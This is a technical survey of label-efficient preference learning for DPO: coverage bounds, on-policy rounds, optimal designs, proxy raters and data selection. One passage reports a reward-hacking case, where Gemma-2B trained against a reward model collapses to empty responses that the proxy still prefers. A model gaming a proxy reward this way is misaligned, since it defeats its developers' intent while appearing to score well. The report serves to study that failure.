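In the example of the blue sky, suppose that only the presence of an analogy matters. The base policy writes one in 4,000 responses with an analogy, and the target policy would write one in two. A yes-or-no feature with probability p has a variance proportional to p(1−p), which is 0.00025 for the base policy and 0.25 for the target, so C is 1,000. Only one pair in 2,000 from the base policy has an analogy on exactly one side, and the labels of all other pairs contain no information about analogies. A developer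 who buys 100,000 labels for pairs from the base policy gets about 50 useful ones. With pairs from the target policy, 100 labels would give about as many.

Kim and colleagues prove that no method of analysing the labels can avoid this waste. If all n pairs come from the base policy, then for some targets the expected distance between the estimated and true parameters is at least of order √(C/n). Reducing the error to ε therefore requires on the order of C/ε² labels. Their proof uses targets that choose almost evenly among d responses, and a base policy that hardly ever produces some of them.

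### How each round improves the next

On-policy DPO draws the first batch of pairs from the base policy, trains on the labels, draws the next batch from the trained policy, and so on. Each update uses only the latest batch. Even a rough first estimate moves the policy closer to the target, so the next batch has better coverage. The same number of labels then gives a smaller error, which improves coverage again.

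If the rewards are bounded, so that β is about 1/R, the bound for one round is

(new error)² ≈ R² · C(r)/n,

where r is the error before the round, C(r) is the worst coverage at that distance, and I have left out constants, logarithms and the number of features.

 The table applies this bound to the analogy example with R = 7 and 5,000 labels per round.

| Round | Responses with an analogy | Coverage C | Error after the round |
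|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025% | 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 11 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 41% | 1.04 | 0.10 |

The first round more than halves the error, and this alone reduces C from 1,000 to 11. By the third round, coverage is almost perfect, and the remaining error is ordinary sampling noise.

In general, Kim and colleagues find that on-policy DPO reaches an error of ε with a total of order

max(R²/ε², C · ln(R/ε))

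labels, up to logarithmic factors. For C = 1,000, R = 7 and ε = 0.1, the first term is 4,900 and the second about 4,250, so the total is about 5,000 labels, compared with 100,000 for pairs from the base policy. The table's total is 15,000 because the formula's first term leaves out the number of rounds. Kim and colleagues show that under a slightly stronger condition on C the developer can avoid most of this extra cost by starting with a large batch, shrinking the next few, and ending with one batch large enough for the final precision.

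The advantage levels off as ε shrinks. Once R²/ε² is the larger term, both totals grow like 1/ε², and their ratio stays at C/R², about 20 in this example. If C were below R², the formulas would show no advantage.

The theorems also don't prove a saving of 95,000 labels. The upper bound for on-policy DPO contains a constant of about 2,800 and further factors for the number of features, which put the bound far above 100,000 labels in this example. The theorems prove a separation only when coverage is much worse than it is here.

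### What the lower bound leaves open

The 100,000 figure applies to a developer who draws pairs at random from the base policy and has all of them labelled. A developer can instead select pairs from a large pool, such as the 120,000 responses in the first section. If one response in 4,000 contains an analogy, the pool would have about 30 of them. Each can be compared with the eleven other responses to its prompt, which gives about 330 useful comparisons. If the features capture analogies, a G-optimal design will give these comparisons a large share of the labels. The developer then makes up for the poor coverage by generating more responses, which costs much less than buying labels.

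So the lower bound doesn't apply to ODPO or to Han and colleagues' design, and it doesn't prove that offline selection needs more labels than several rounds of feedback. But selection is still limited to the pool, which would probably contain no analogy if the base policy wrote one only once in four million responses. The developer would then need a much larger pool, another source of responses, or a model that has moved towards the target.

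### Two rounds with a design prepared in advance

Kim and colleagues also combine the two approaches. Their second algorithm needs only two rounds, and its guarantee doesn't depend on C. It relies on what they call a preferential G-optimal design, which the developer computes before training:

1. For each prompt, find the distribution over responses that minimizes the largest prediction variance, measuring each response's features from their average under that distribution. The features need centring because labels reveal only differences between responses to the same prompt.
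2. Subtract that average from the features of every response to the prompt.
3. Compute a G-optimal design over all prompts and responses with the centred features, and keep only the total share that each prompt receives.
4. To generate a comparison, draw a prompt according to these shares, then draw two responses from the distribution found for that prompt in step 1.

In the first round, half of the comparisons come from this design and half from the base policy on ordinary prompts. The developer then trains a policy on the labels with DPO. The second round has the same size and mixture, but the newly trained policy replaces the base policy. A second DPO fit gives the final policy.

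The design's comparisons keep the first estimate from being badly wrong about any response, so the policy after one round already covers the target well. In the second round, pairs from that policy concentrate the labels on the differences that matter for the target. Only the half of the second batch that comes from this policy depends on feedback, so three quarters of all comparisons can be chosen before any feedback arrives.

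If β is about 1/R and ε is at most of order 1/d, the algorithm reaches an error of ε with on the order of dR²/ε² labels per round, up to logarithmic factors. The error is defined as √(eᵀV(π*)e), where e is the error in the fitted parameter. By the approximation in the previous section, the loss in J is about βε²/2. With d = 10, R = 7 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 49,000 labels per round. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 5,000, which is based on a different measure of error and leaves out d.

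C drops out of the bound because the design can select any response, including ones the base policy almost never writes. But nobody can list every possible response for a language model, so in practice the developer has to compute the design over a sampled pool, and the same limit applies.

Step 1 also requires a separate optimization for every prompt, which means 10,000 of them in the running example. Kim and colleagues leave open whether this can be avoided. For a small pool the work may be trivial. With twelve responses per prompt and a hundred or more features, the twelve centred feature vectors normally span eleven dimensions, the most that twelve points can, and the best distribution then gives each response a probability of one twelfth. The optimization becomes a burden when a prompt has many more responses than there are features.

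The other open question is whether a different choice of prompt shares would reduce the design's largest variance to order d, which would remove the factor d from the number of labels. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem gives a largest variance of d for an ordinary G-optimal design, but Kim and colleagues can only guarantee d² for theirs.

The gap seems to come from choosing the prompt first and then drawing the two responses independently. ODPO instead assigns a share to each whole comparison and reaches d. Subtracting the prompt's average from a response's features gives an average of feature differences, so ODPO's design also keeps the variance of the result at or below d. The two-round algorithm may therefore be able to use that design, although someone would have to check that the rest of the proof still holds. ODPO has to consider every pair of responses, which is easy with twelve responses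 per prompt and hard with thousands.

### Sampling more informative pairs between rounds

On-policy DPO draws both responses from the current policy. Feng and colleagues change this step. Their method, PILAF, uses the reward that DPO has implicitly learned so far,

r_θ(x,y) = β log[π_θ(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

to define two variants of the current policy π_θ. The optimistic variant multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r_θ) and the conservative one by exp(−r_θ), after which both are rescaled to sum to one. For half of the comparisons, PILAF draws both responses from the current policy. For the other half, it draws one response from each variant.

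This mixture compensates for σ′, the factor that makes labels less informative when raters are predictable. Let Δ be the difference in r_θ between two responses. The exact version of the method draws a pair with probability proportional to its probability under the current policy times 1 + cosh Δ. Because σ′(Δ) = 1/(2 + 2 cosh Δ), the two factors cancel, and a pair whose label is expected to carry half as much information is drawn twice as often.

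As a result, a gradient step that lowers the DPO loss moves the policy's parameters, to a first approximation, in the direction that increases J fastest. Feng and colleagues also prove that, for any reward, the final loss in J is at most of order d/n for large n.

They call PILAF optimal, but it isn't the best possible design in the sense of Han and colleagues. When the current policy equals the reference policy, r_θ is zero and PILAF is the same as drawing pairs from the reference policy, so it can't help in the first round, before there is any feedback. In the three-response example of the previous section, pairs drawn this way needed 8% more labels than the best design.

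For a language model, PILAF approximates the two variants one token at a time. If h_θ and h₀ are the scores that the current and reference models give to each possible next token, the optimistic variant uses (1+β)h_θ − βh₀ and the conservative one (1−β)h_θ + βh₀. Both variants require running two models, so generating a pair takes 1.5 times the usual computation on average, but the number of labels per pair stays the same.

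### Tests on language models

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often they updated the model that writes the responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on math problems and ordinary user requests. A program checked the math answers and a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the other responses, so no feedback came from people. The table shows accuracy on Math500, a set of math problems, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as judge.

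| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Refreshing the model occasionally worked about as well as refreshing it after every update, and much better than never refreshing it. But training on user requests took 1,500 updates, so even a refresh every ten updates means 150 rounds, which is a lot for human labelling. Training on these requests was too unstable with 100 updates between refreshes. The reward model also scored every response, and training paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Human raters who see two responses at a time would need many extra labels to find such pairs.

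Kim and colleagues tested one to three rounds, which is closer to what a vendor could deliver. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general conversation, again with a reward model as the rater. The starting model had a length-corrected win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval. Offline DPO reached 41.3% after three passes over its data, and on-policy DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after one, two and three rounds. Part of the on-policy advantage may come from having more labels, because on-policy training gets new labels in every round while offline training reuses the old ones. The experiments didn't include the two-round design.

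To test PILAF, Feng and colleagues compared several ways of sampling pairs, using the same number of labels for each. They started from Llama-3.1-8B and fine-tuned it on the preferred responses in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In place of raters, they used the reward model Skywork-Reward-8B, but only to choose the better of two responses, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues used Athene to score every response. All methods shared an ordinary first round and differed in the second. Final J was −12.30 for PILAF and −13.68 for pairs from the current policy. The closest competitor, which draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy and also modifies the DPO loss, reached −12.80.

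PILAF matched the other methods' final reward after about 40% less training, and therefore with about 40% fewer labels in that round. In a second experiment with new labels after every update, J was −6.42 for PILAF, −7.11 for pairs from the current policy and −6.77 for the best competitor, which generates eight responses and uses DPO's implicit reward to pick the two for labelling. The simulated raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as PILAF's theory assumes, but human raters may not.

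## Letting a model answer in place of the rater

In the language-model experiments in the previous section, reward models and programs supplied several rounds of feedback in place of human raters. A developer who lacks human feedback can deliberately do the same with a proxy rater, a language model or reward model that answers comparisons in place of a human. A proxy rater answers almost at once, so an algorithm that needs a label before each choice can run all 10,000 steps without waiting for a person. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) runs selection rules from the bandit literature this way, with a language model as the rater. A proxy rater would also make APO and the algorithms in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* practical.

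The drawback of using a proxy depends on what the developer does with its answers. The developer can train the model on them, or use them only to choose which comparisons to send to humans and then train on the human labels alone.

### The floor under training on proxy labels

Let r be the human reward and r̃ the reward that the proxy's answers follow, and suppose that they differ by at most η on every candidate response. (This η is a single number, unrelated to the reward weights in Han and colleagues' method.) Let y* be the best response to a prompt according to r, and ỹ the best according to r̃. Then

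r(y*) − r(ỹ) ≤ [r̃(y*) + η] − [r̃(ỹ) − η] ≤ 2η,

where the last step holds because r̃(ỹ) is at least r̃(y*). With a limited number of proxy labels, the developer may not find ỹ exactly. If the adaptive algorithm guarantees a regret of at most ρ(T) for the reward behind its T labels, the regret for the human reward is at most ρ(T) + 2η. More proxy labels shrink ρ(T), but they don't affect 2η.

Suppose that answer A to the sky question has a human reward of 0.60 and answer B has 0.25, while the proxy's rewards are 0.42 and 0.44. The proxy is never off by more than 0.19, but it ranks B first. Choosing B loses 0.35, just under the bound of 0.38. If the proxy's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, it prefers B 50.5% of the time, so a million proxy labels would almost certainly favour B. A hundred human labels would favour A about 96% of the time. Even a single human label would favour A 59%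 of the time, for an average loss of 0.14, compared with 0.35 from the million proxy labels.

The bound describes the worst case. If the best response's reward exceeds every other response's by more than 2η, the proxy also ranks it first, so there is no loss. A proxy that overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount also causes no loss, since only reward differences matter.

The condition that η holds for every candidate is hard to satisfy once training begins. Training moves the model towards responses that the proxy scores highly, including those it overrates, and an η measured on the starting model's responses may not hold for these new ones. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which the small model Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless using online DPO, with the reward model Beaver-7B as the rater. The average response shrank from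 206 characters to 59 after 200 training steps and to 4 after 300. From step 500 on, all sixteen sampled responses were empty, yet Beaver-7B preferred the trained model to the starting model more than 70% of the time.

### Learning from scores instead of answers

A reward model scores each response, so turning two scores into a yes-or-no answer loses information. Kim and colleagues study reward distillation, which trains the policy to reproduce the score difference instead. For a pair y and y′, the loss can be the squared gap between r̃(x,y) − r̃(x,y′) and the implicit reward difference in the DPO loss.

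Scores have no sampling noise. In the first section's example, with detail and plain wording as features, 100 yes-or-no labels left a standard error of about 0.30 on each weight. Two score differences, one along each feature, would give both of the scorer's weights exactly. Because linear rewards leave little to study, Kim and colleagues analyse more general classes of reward functions. They prove that with n new pairs per round the error falls like 1/n, compared with 1/√n for on-policy DPO. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 100 score differences instead of 10,000 labels.

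The learned policy quickly approaches the policy that is best for the reward model. The bound on its distance from the human target is the largest of three terms. One shrinks like 1/n, and another shrinks by a constant factor with each round. The third, ε_RM, does not shrink with more data. It is the reward model's average error on the target policy's responses, after subtracting any part of the error shared by all responses to a prompt, divided by β.

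Because ε_RM is an average, a badly overrated response adds little to it if the target policy rarely produces that response, whereas a single such response can determine η. But ε_RM divides the reward error by β, so even small errors matter. With β = 0.05, the value in Kim and colleagues' chat experiments with DPO, an average reward error of 0.1 gives an ε_RM of 2. The 1/n rate also requires the class of reward functions to contain the reward model's scores. Otherwise, the rate returns to 1/√n.

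In those experiments, the faster rate didn't produce a better model. After three rounds with new responses, a form of distillation reached a length-corrected win rate of 44.0% on AlpacaEval, compared with 45.4% for DPO. One possible reason is that reward-model labels are so plentiful that sampling noise was never the main limit.

The win rate of REBEL, an earlier distillation method, peaked at 43.8% in round three and fell to 42.9% by round five. REBEL measures each round's change from the previous policy instead of the reference policy, so every round adds the reward again. After K rounds the policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(K r̃/β), and any error in r̃ is multiplied by K. Kim and colleagues correct this by subtracting the reward already in the policy. With this correction, the win rate was still rising in round five, at 44.1%.

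### Selecting comparisons when labels are nearly free

Adaptive selection is meant to save labels, and a proxy makes labels easy to get, so it is unclear how much a developer gains from combining them. Oh and colleagues tested this in online DPO with four models of up to 7 billion parameters. At each step, the current model wrote several responses per prompt, and a proxy labelled a fixed number of pairs, chosen either at random or by an active rule. The rule picks the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward.

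The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions, averaged over three runs. The same judge supplied the labels and then compared the trained model with the starting model.

| Judge | Win rate with random pairs | Win rate with active selection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per cycle, 181 seconds instead of 9.

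Oh and colleagues do see one possible use for it. When they trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random selection lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points with one reward model and 12.4 with another, while active selection lowered it by at most 0.4. The large spread between runs suggests that a few runs collapsed and the rest were fine. But on general instructions, with one of the same reward models, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under active selection and gained 1.1 under random selection, so active selection doesn't reliably protect benchmark accuracy.

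This is good evidence against one selection rule but weaker evidence against selection in general, because the rule favours pairs with a large implicit reward gap. The current model can already predict the labels of these pairs, and σ′ is small for them. Oh and colleagues didn't test a rule based on the design matrix.

When labels are cheap, a developer can still save computation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), present DOTA, which chooses prompts before the model has written any responses to them. It groups similar prompts into clusters and samples a few from each chosen cluster. The model writes two responses to each sampled prompt, and a reward model picks the better one, y⁺, over the other, y⁻. DOTA then computes

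log π(y⁻|x) − log π(y⁺|x),

which is large when the model is much more likely to write the rejected response. Clusters with a high average supply more prompts, and a bonus for rarely sampled clusters keeps the selection varied.

With Llama-3-8B and 30% of the prompts per round, DOTA reached 50.6% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Training on a random 30% gave 44.2%, and training on all prompts gave 48.2%. DOTA used about as much computation as the random 30% and less than a third as much as training on all prompts.

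Zhang and colleagues justify the score by arguing that a higher value means a larger gradient, and so more to learn from the pair. This doesn't follow from their derivation, which makes the gradient roughly proportional to the slope of the log ratio, and that slope can be small even when the log ratio is large. The support for DOTA therefore comes from the experiments. The score could also amplify the proxy's errors, because the pairs on which the reward model and the language model differ most probably include some where the reward model is wrong.

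### Using the proxy only to choose the questions

A developer can avoid the 2η floor by keeping the proxy's answers out of the training data. The adaptive algorithm runs on the proxy's answers and produces a list of comparisons. The developer discards the answers, sends the list to human raters, and fits the reward to the human labels alone. This still counts as offline selection, since the list is complete before any human label arrives. With a poor proxy, the developer needs more human labels, but the fit still converges to the human reward if the list covers the relevant directions.

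This procedure also avoids the extra factor of √d that appeared in the available error bound for the linear problem when each choice depended on earlier rewards. Its choices depend on the proxy's answers, not on the human labels used in the final fit, so the smaller bound for a fixed list applies.

That bound has three conditions. First, the proxy must not have learned from any label used in the final fit, so any earlier human labels used to train it must be left out. Second, the human labels must be independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model with a single θ*. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual form of this assumption, in which each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population, and examines how far real annotators satisfy it. Third, the list must provide information about every direction that affects the choice, and a confident but mistaken proxy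 can prevent this.

The ten-dimensional problem with the near copy shows how much that last condition matters. An even spread needed 1,000 observations to include e₂ often enough. Suppose half the budget goes to the even spread and half to the allocation that would be ideal if the proxy were right. If the proxy is right, about 200 observations are enough. If it is wrong and its half goes entirely to other options, 2,000 are needed. In that case, no budget would be enough without the even half, because nobody would ever observe e₂. Similarly, a developer who reserves half the human labels for a G-optimal design needs at most twice as many labels as that design would need alone for the same worst-case precision, however bad the proxy is.

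*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses the model being trained to choose which pairs raters will label. In each round, the current model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. For each response, ActiveDPO computes the gradient of DPO's implicit reward, meaning how much a small change in each model parameter would change that reward. It then applies the label-free rule from the linear problem, with these gradients as the features, until it has picked 50 pairs. Raters label those pairs, the model trains on the labels, and the next round uses new responses and new gradients.

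A language model has so many parameters that the design matrix for this rule would be too large to store, so ActiveDPO compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection. It also scales all gradients to length 1, because shorter responses tend to have larger gradients and the rule would otherwise favour them. Lin and colleagues bound the error in the estimated reward difference by the uncertainty the rule measures, without assuming a linear reward. The bound applies to very wide, fully connected networks, and they argue that it extends to transformers, the networks used in language models.

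The ActiveDPO experiments used three models to summarize Reddit posts and write long answers to questions. ActiveDPO generally achieved higher average rewards than random selection, APO, and an earlier rule that also uses differences in implicit reward, though the methods scored about the same on summaries with Llama-2-7B. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiments don't test the method with human raters.

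In another test, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different sets of examples and then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that produced the highest win rate for one version produced the lowest for the other. So a proxy that differs a lot from the model being trained may lead to the wrong choice of comparisons, even if it predicts human preferences well.

ActiveDPO collects only 50 labels per round, which may explain why its gains seem to conflict with the results of Oh and colleagues. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) also finds that adaptive pairing clearly beats the alternatives when the labelling budget is tight. Its best method arranges responses in a Swiss tournament and chooses the pairings expected to be most informative. Selection probably matters most when labels are scarce, as they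 are for a developer who pays human raters but not for one who trains on proxy labels.

### How far proxies are from human raters

A proxy's error depends heavily on the task. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people checked whether responses broke specific written rules. The language-model judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. On a less clear-cut task, *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement with the human majority was 0.48 for GPT-5.4 and 0.59 for GPT-5.5, compared with 0.72 between human experts.

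Adding judges doesn't necessarily help, because they can share the same errors. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in model responses, people chose the response they preferred from a pair or called a tie. When predicting these choices, a majority vote of eight untrained judges scored about 50 out of 100 at best, lower than a single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences.

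These figures are averages, so they don't estimate η, which is the largest error over all candidates. Individual raters are also noisy. If two responses differ in reward by 1, a judge that always picks the better one agrees with a random rater 73% of the time, while two random raters agree only 61% of the time. A judge that agrees with humans as often as humans agree with each other may therefore make many mistakes.

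The same calculation shows how proxy labels can be less noisy than human ones. This might explain a result in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), which used a probe as the proxy. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. In a small test with four annotators, a model trained on the probe's labels won 76.2% of comparisons against one trained on 50,000 original labels.

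### Dividing the labels between humans and the proxy

A developer can also keep the proxy's labels in the training data and use a few human labels to correct them. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) does this for DPO, and *DeDPO* (2026) takes a similar approach for image generators. The basic form of the correction estimates the loss under human labels by adding two averages:

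- the loss with proxy labels, averaged over all comparisons;
- the loss with the human label minus the loss with the proxy label, averaged over the comparisons that humans also judged.

If humans judged a random sample, the second average cancels the proxy's bias in expectation. This removes the 2η floor, and the proxy's quality then affects only the precision of the estimate.

Suppose a proxy judges 10,000 comparisons and picks the longer response in 70% of them. Humans judge a random 500 of these, pick the longer response in 62%, and agree with the proxy on 86%. The correction lowers the estimate to 62% and makes it about as precise as one based on 820 human labels alone. If humans and the proxy agreed on only 60%, the estimate would be about as precise as one based on 290 human labels, fewer than the 500 collected, so the developer would do better to ignore the proxy. *Prediction-Powered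 LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes an existing refinement that adjusts how much weight the proxy gets. It also notes that most methods of this kind assume that nobody used earlier preferences to choose the comparisons.

*RLTHF* (2025) trains a reward model on a language model's labels and uses it to find the labels that are most likely to be wrong. The method automatically flips those that look most clearly reversed, and human annotation starts with the next most doubtful ones. This directs human effort to where it probably corrects the most errors. But the human-labeled examples aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to correct the bias in the remaining labels without further adjustment.

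*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) randomly selects items for human review. It tests target budgets of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 human labels, or 5%, 10% and 15% of the items. Its method needed fewer human labels than the others compared, with the largest relative reduction at the smallest budget. Its conclusions remained valid when the LLM judges' errors were strongly correlated, and even when the link between true quality and every judge's verdict was reversed on about 8% of the items. The method is for statistical inference, and the tests don't show how well a model would perform after training on labels corrected this way.

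## Selecting from comparisons that already have labels

Sometimes people have already judged every comparison in the pool, for an earlier model or a public dataset. The fifth relaxation lets the selection method use these labels instead of the proxy raters' guesses from the previous section. The developer can then estimate θ* before choosing any comparisons, which removes the obstacle that the other relaxations work around.

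Selecting from comparisons that already have labels can't save any human effort on that dataset. Papers use "preference data selection" for selection both before and after labeling. A claim that 10% of the data is enough could therefore mean that raters judge only 10,000 of 100,000 comparisons, as with ODPO, or that they have judged all 100,000 and the developer trains on 10,000 of them, as with the methods in this section.

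Training on a selected subset saves the developer computation, but less than the share of data discarded suggests. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, timed their method on Skywork, a dataset of 77,000 comparisons. Selecting 10% and training on it took 83 minutes, while training on everything took 126. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, training took about 13 of the 83 minutes, and most of the rest went into scoring every comparison with two language models. Selection may also remove bad labels, in which case the smaller dataset could produce a better model.

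### A D-optimal subset for DPO

*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same algorithm for both tasks. The first version, ADPO, requests labels one at a time. The second, ADPO+, starts with N labelled comparisons and selects n of them for training.

Both versions linearize DPO at the last layer of the language model. They treat everything below that layer as fixed and assume a policy of the form π_θ(y|x) ∝ exp(⟨θ, ψ(x,y)⟩), as Han and colleagues do. For a comparison with feature difference b, the DPO loss then depends on θ only through

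u = β(⟨θ, b⟩ − c), where c = log[π₀(y|x)/π₀(y′|x)],

and the predicted chance that the rater prefers y is σ(u). This is ordinary logistic regression with a known offset c for each comparison. ADPO+ has four steps:

1. Compute b and c for all N comparisons.
2. Fit θ̂ to all N labels, and use it to compute u for each comparison.
3. Start with H = γI, where γ is a small positive number. Select the remaining comparison with the largest β²σ′(u) · bᵀH⁻¹b, add β²σ′(u) b bᵀ to H, and repeat until n comparisons are selected.
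4. Train the language model with DPO on those n comparisons and their labels.

The third step approximates a D-optimal design, the selection that maximizes the determinant of the information matrix H. Adding one comparison multiplies this determinant by 1 + β²σ′(u) bᵀH⁻¹b, and the step picks the comparison with the largest factor. In the experiments, Kveton and colleagues save time by searching only 256 randomly chosen candidates at each step.

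The existing labels affect the selection only through θ̂, which determines σ′. Two comparisons with the same b and c therefore have the same priority, even if raters answered them differently. If σ′ were constant, step 3 would be the label-free rule from the linear problem.

How much the labels can change the selection depends on β. Kveton and colleagues assume that θ, b and c all have size at most 1, so u lies between −2β and 2β. Within that range, σ′ varies by a factor of at most 2.4 when β = 1, but only by about 1% when β = 0.1, where the labels make almost no difference. Real responses can easily exceed the bound on c, because c sums log-probability differences over every token.

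### The bound and its tests

Kveton and colleagues measure success by the logit error, which is the difference between the trained policy's u and the optimal policy's u for the same comparison. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest logit error over the pool is at most of order

d · √(log(1/δ)/n),

up to other logarithmic factors. An error of 0.1 changes the predicted preference probability by at most 0.025. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* classes this as a worst-case guarantee. It has the same order for ADPO, which starts with no labels, so having all the labels in advance doesn't improve the rate.

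Besides the linear form and the size limits, the proof needs two assumptions. One is that the pool is diverse enough that, although each comparison can be used only once, the best remaining one is always at least 1/κ times as informative as any in the pool, used or not. Suppose one comparison in the pool concerns plain wording and the rest concern detail. With β = γ = 1 and σ′ = 0.25, after ADPO+ has used the plain-wording comparison and 100 others, the plain-wording comparison would still be about 21 times as informative as any that remain. So κ must be at least 21, and it keeps growing with n. Kveton and colleagues give no upper bound on κ.

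The other assumption is that each selected label is independent of the earlier ones, given what the algorithm has seen. This is natural for ADPO, which requests a label after choosing the comparison. ADPO+ violates the assumption because θ̂ has already been fitted to the labels that ADPO+ then selects. With many labels, each one has little influence on θ̂, so the violation is probably small, but the proof doesn't cover it.

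The first experiments turn image classification into simulated preferences, with 65,536 comparisons and 384 features. ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 comparisons to match the maximum logit error of random selection with 32,768, and fewer than 16,384 to match that of APO with 32,768. This version of APO ignores σ′, so the difference between it and ADPO+ is roughly the contribution of the labels, which reduce the number of comparisons needed by a bit more than half.

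That saving is probably close to the largest possible. Kveton and colleagues define the optimal policy in this experiment as the DPO fit to all 65,536 labels, which is the θ̂ that ADPO+ computes in its second step. The algorithm therefore selects comparisons using the same parameter it is scored against. Knowing θ* saved somewhat less in the simulation by Mukherjee and colleagues.

If the policy really were linear, the developer could stop at step 2, after fitting θ̂ to all the data, and wouldn't need to select a subset. The selection is useful only if the last-layer fit, which takes little compute, is a good guide for training the whole network. The theory doesn't address whether it is.

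Kveton and colleagues test this with Llama-3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Phi-3 on 5,000 comparisons from Nectar. ADPO+ was clearly best on the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses and on the DPO loss, but no method was clearly best on accuracy, which they suggest is because many responses are too similar in quality to order reliably. All three measures are averages over the same 5,000 comparisons that the methods choose from, so they don't show whether the trained models write better responses. A larger reward gap isn't necessarily better either, because the correct gap is finite when raters disagree.

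### Small gaps against large margins

Other methods use the label more directly. They use a selector model to assign a reward to each response, then score the comparison by the reward of the rater's preferred response minus the reward of the other. Papers call this difference a gap or a margin. It is positive if the selector agrees with the label and negative if it doesn't.

Qi and colleagues keep the comparisons with the smallest reward gaps. They use the implicit DPO rewards of a Llama-3 model that has already had preference training, measured relative to the version before that training. Qi and colleagues argue that small gaps mark difficult cases that a model can learn more from, because the gradient of the DPO loss contains the factor σ(−gap), which is near zero when the gap is large and positive.

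In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) keep the comparisons with the largest margins. They argue that label errors pull the fitted reward towards zero, and that a label is less likely to be wrong when the margin is large. Their method, BeeS, takes one margin from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and another from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that they trained with DPO on 2,000 random comparisons. It converts each margin to a score between 0 and 1 and combines the two scores as if they were independent evidence that the label is right. Two scores of 0.9 give 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5, so a comparison needs support from both models.

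Both groups trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models with DPO on 10% of UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 comparisons. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Rule | Model trained | Selected 10% | Random 10% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large margins (Deng and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B, base | 19.5% | 12.3% | 17.3% |
| Large margins (Deng and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B, instruct | 30.0% | 22.7% | 28.6% |
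| Small gaps (Qi and colleagues) | Tulu 3 8B, before preference training | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |

The case for large margins is stronger here. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so a win rate of 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Qi and colleagues' small-gap rule beat random selection by 0.9 points, while BeeS beat random selection by more than 7. The small-gap rule also beat random selection on three other datasets, by 1.0 to 1.3 points, so it may have a small real advantage.

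The rule worked better for training reward models. In tests with Gemma-2-2B, it beat random selection on all four datasets by 1.3 to 4.0 points of accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better response. It fell short of training on all the data on three of the four. On Skywork, accuracy on reasoning questions was 61.4% with the rule's selection, compared with 83.5% with the full dataset.

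*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) contradicts the small-gap rule more directly. It classes examples with high validation loss as difficult, and training on them lowered the win rate by 9.4% in experiments with four starting models and UltraFeedback. If that loss is the DPO loss, −log σ(gap), then the examples with the highest loss have the lowest gaps, and both papers rank examples in the same way.

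### What might explain the conflict

Model size is an unlikely explanation, since the table compares models of the same size. Deng and colleagues also found that BeeS beat training on all the data with Mistral-7B (26.0% against 18.0%), Qwen-2.5-7B (46.2% against 39.7%) and, barely, Qwen-2.5-14B (50.2% against 50.0%). The advantage might disappear in larger models, but three models from two families are too few to show that.

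How a small gap is defined matters more. Qi and colleagues rank comparisons by the signed gap, so they first select those where the selector disagrees most strongly with the label, not those where it is unsure. This doesn't match their own reasoning, in which they set negative gaps aside as undesirable and conclude that gaps near zero are best. Their argument also applies to the gap under the model being trained. When DPO starts, that model equals the reference policy, so every gap is zero and the factor is ½ for every comparison.

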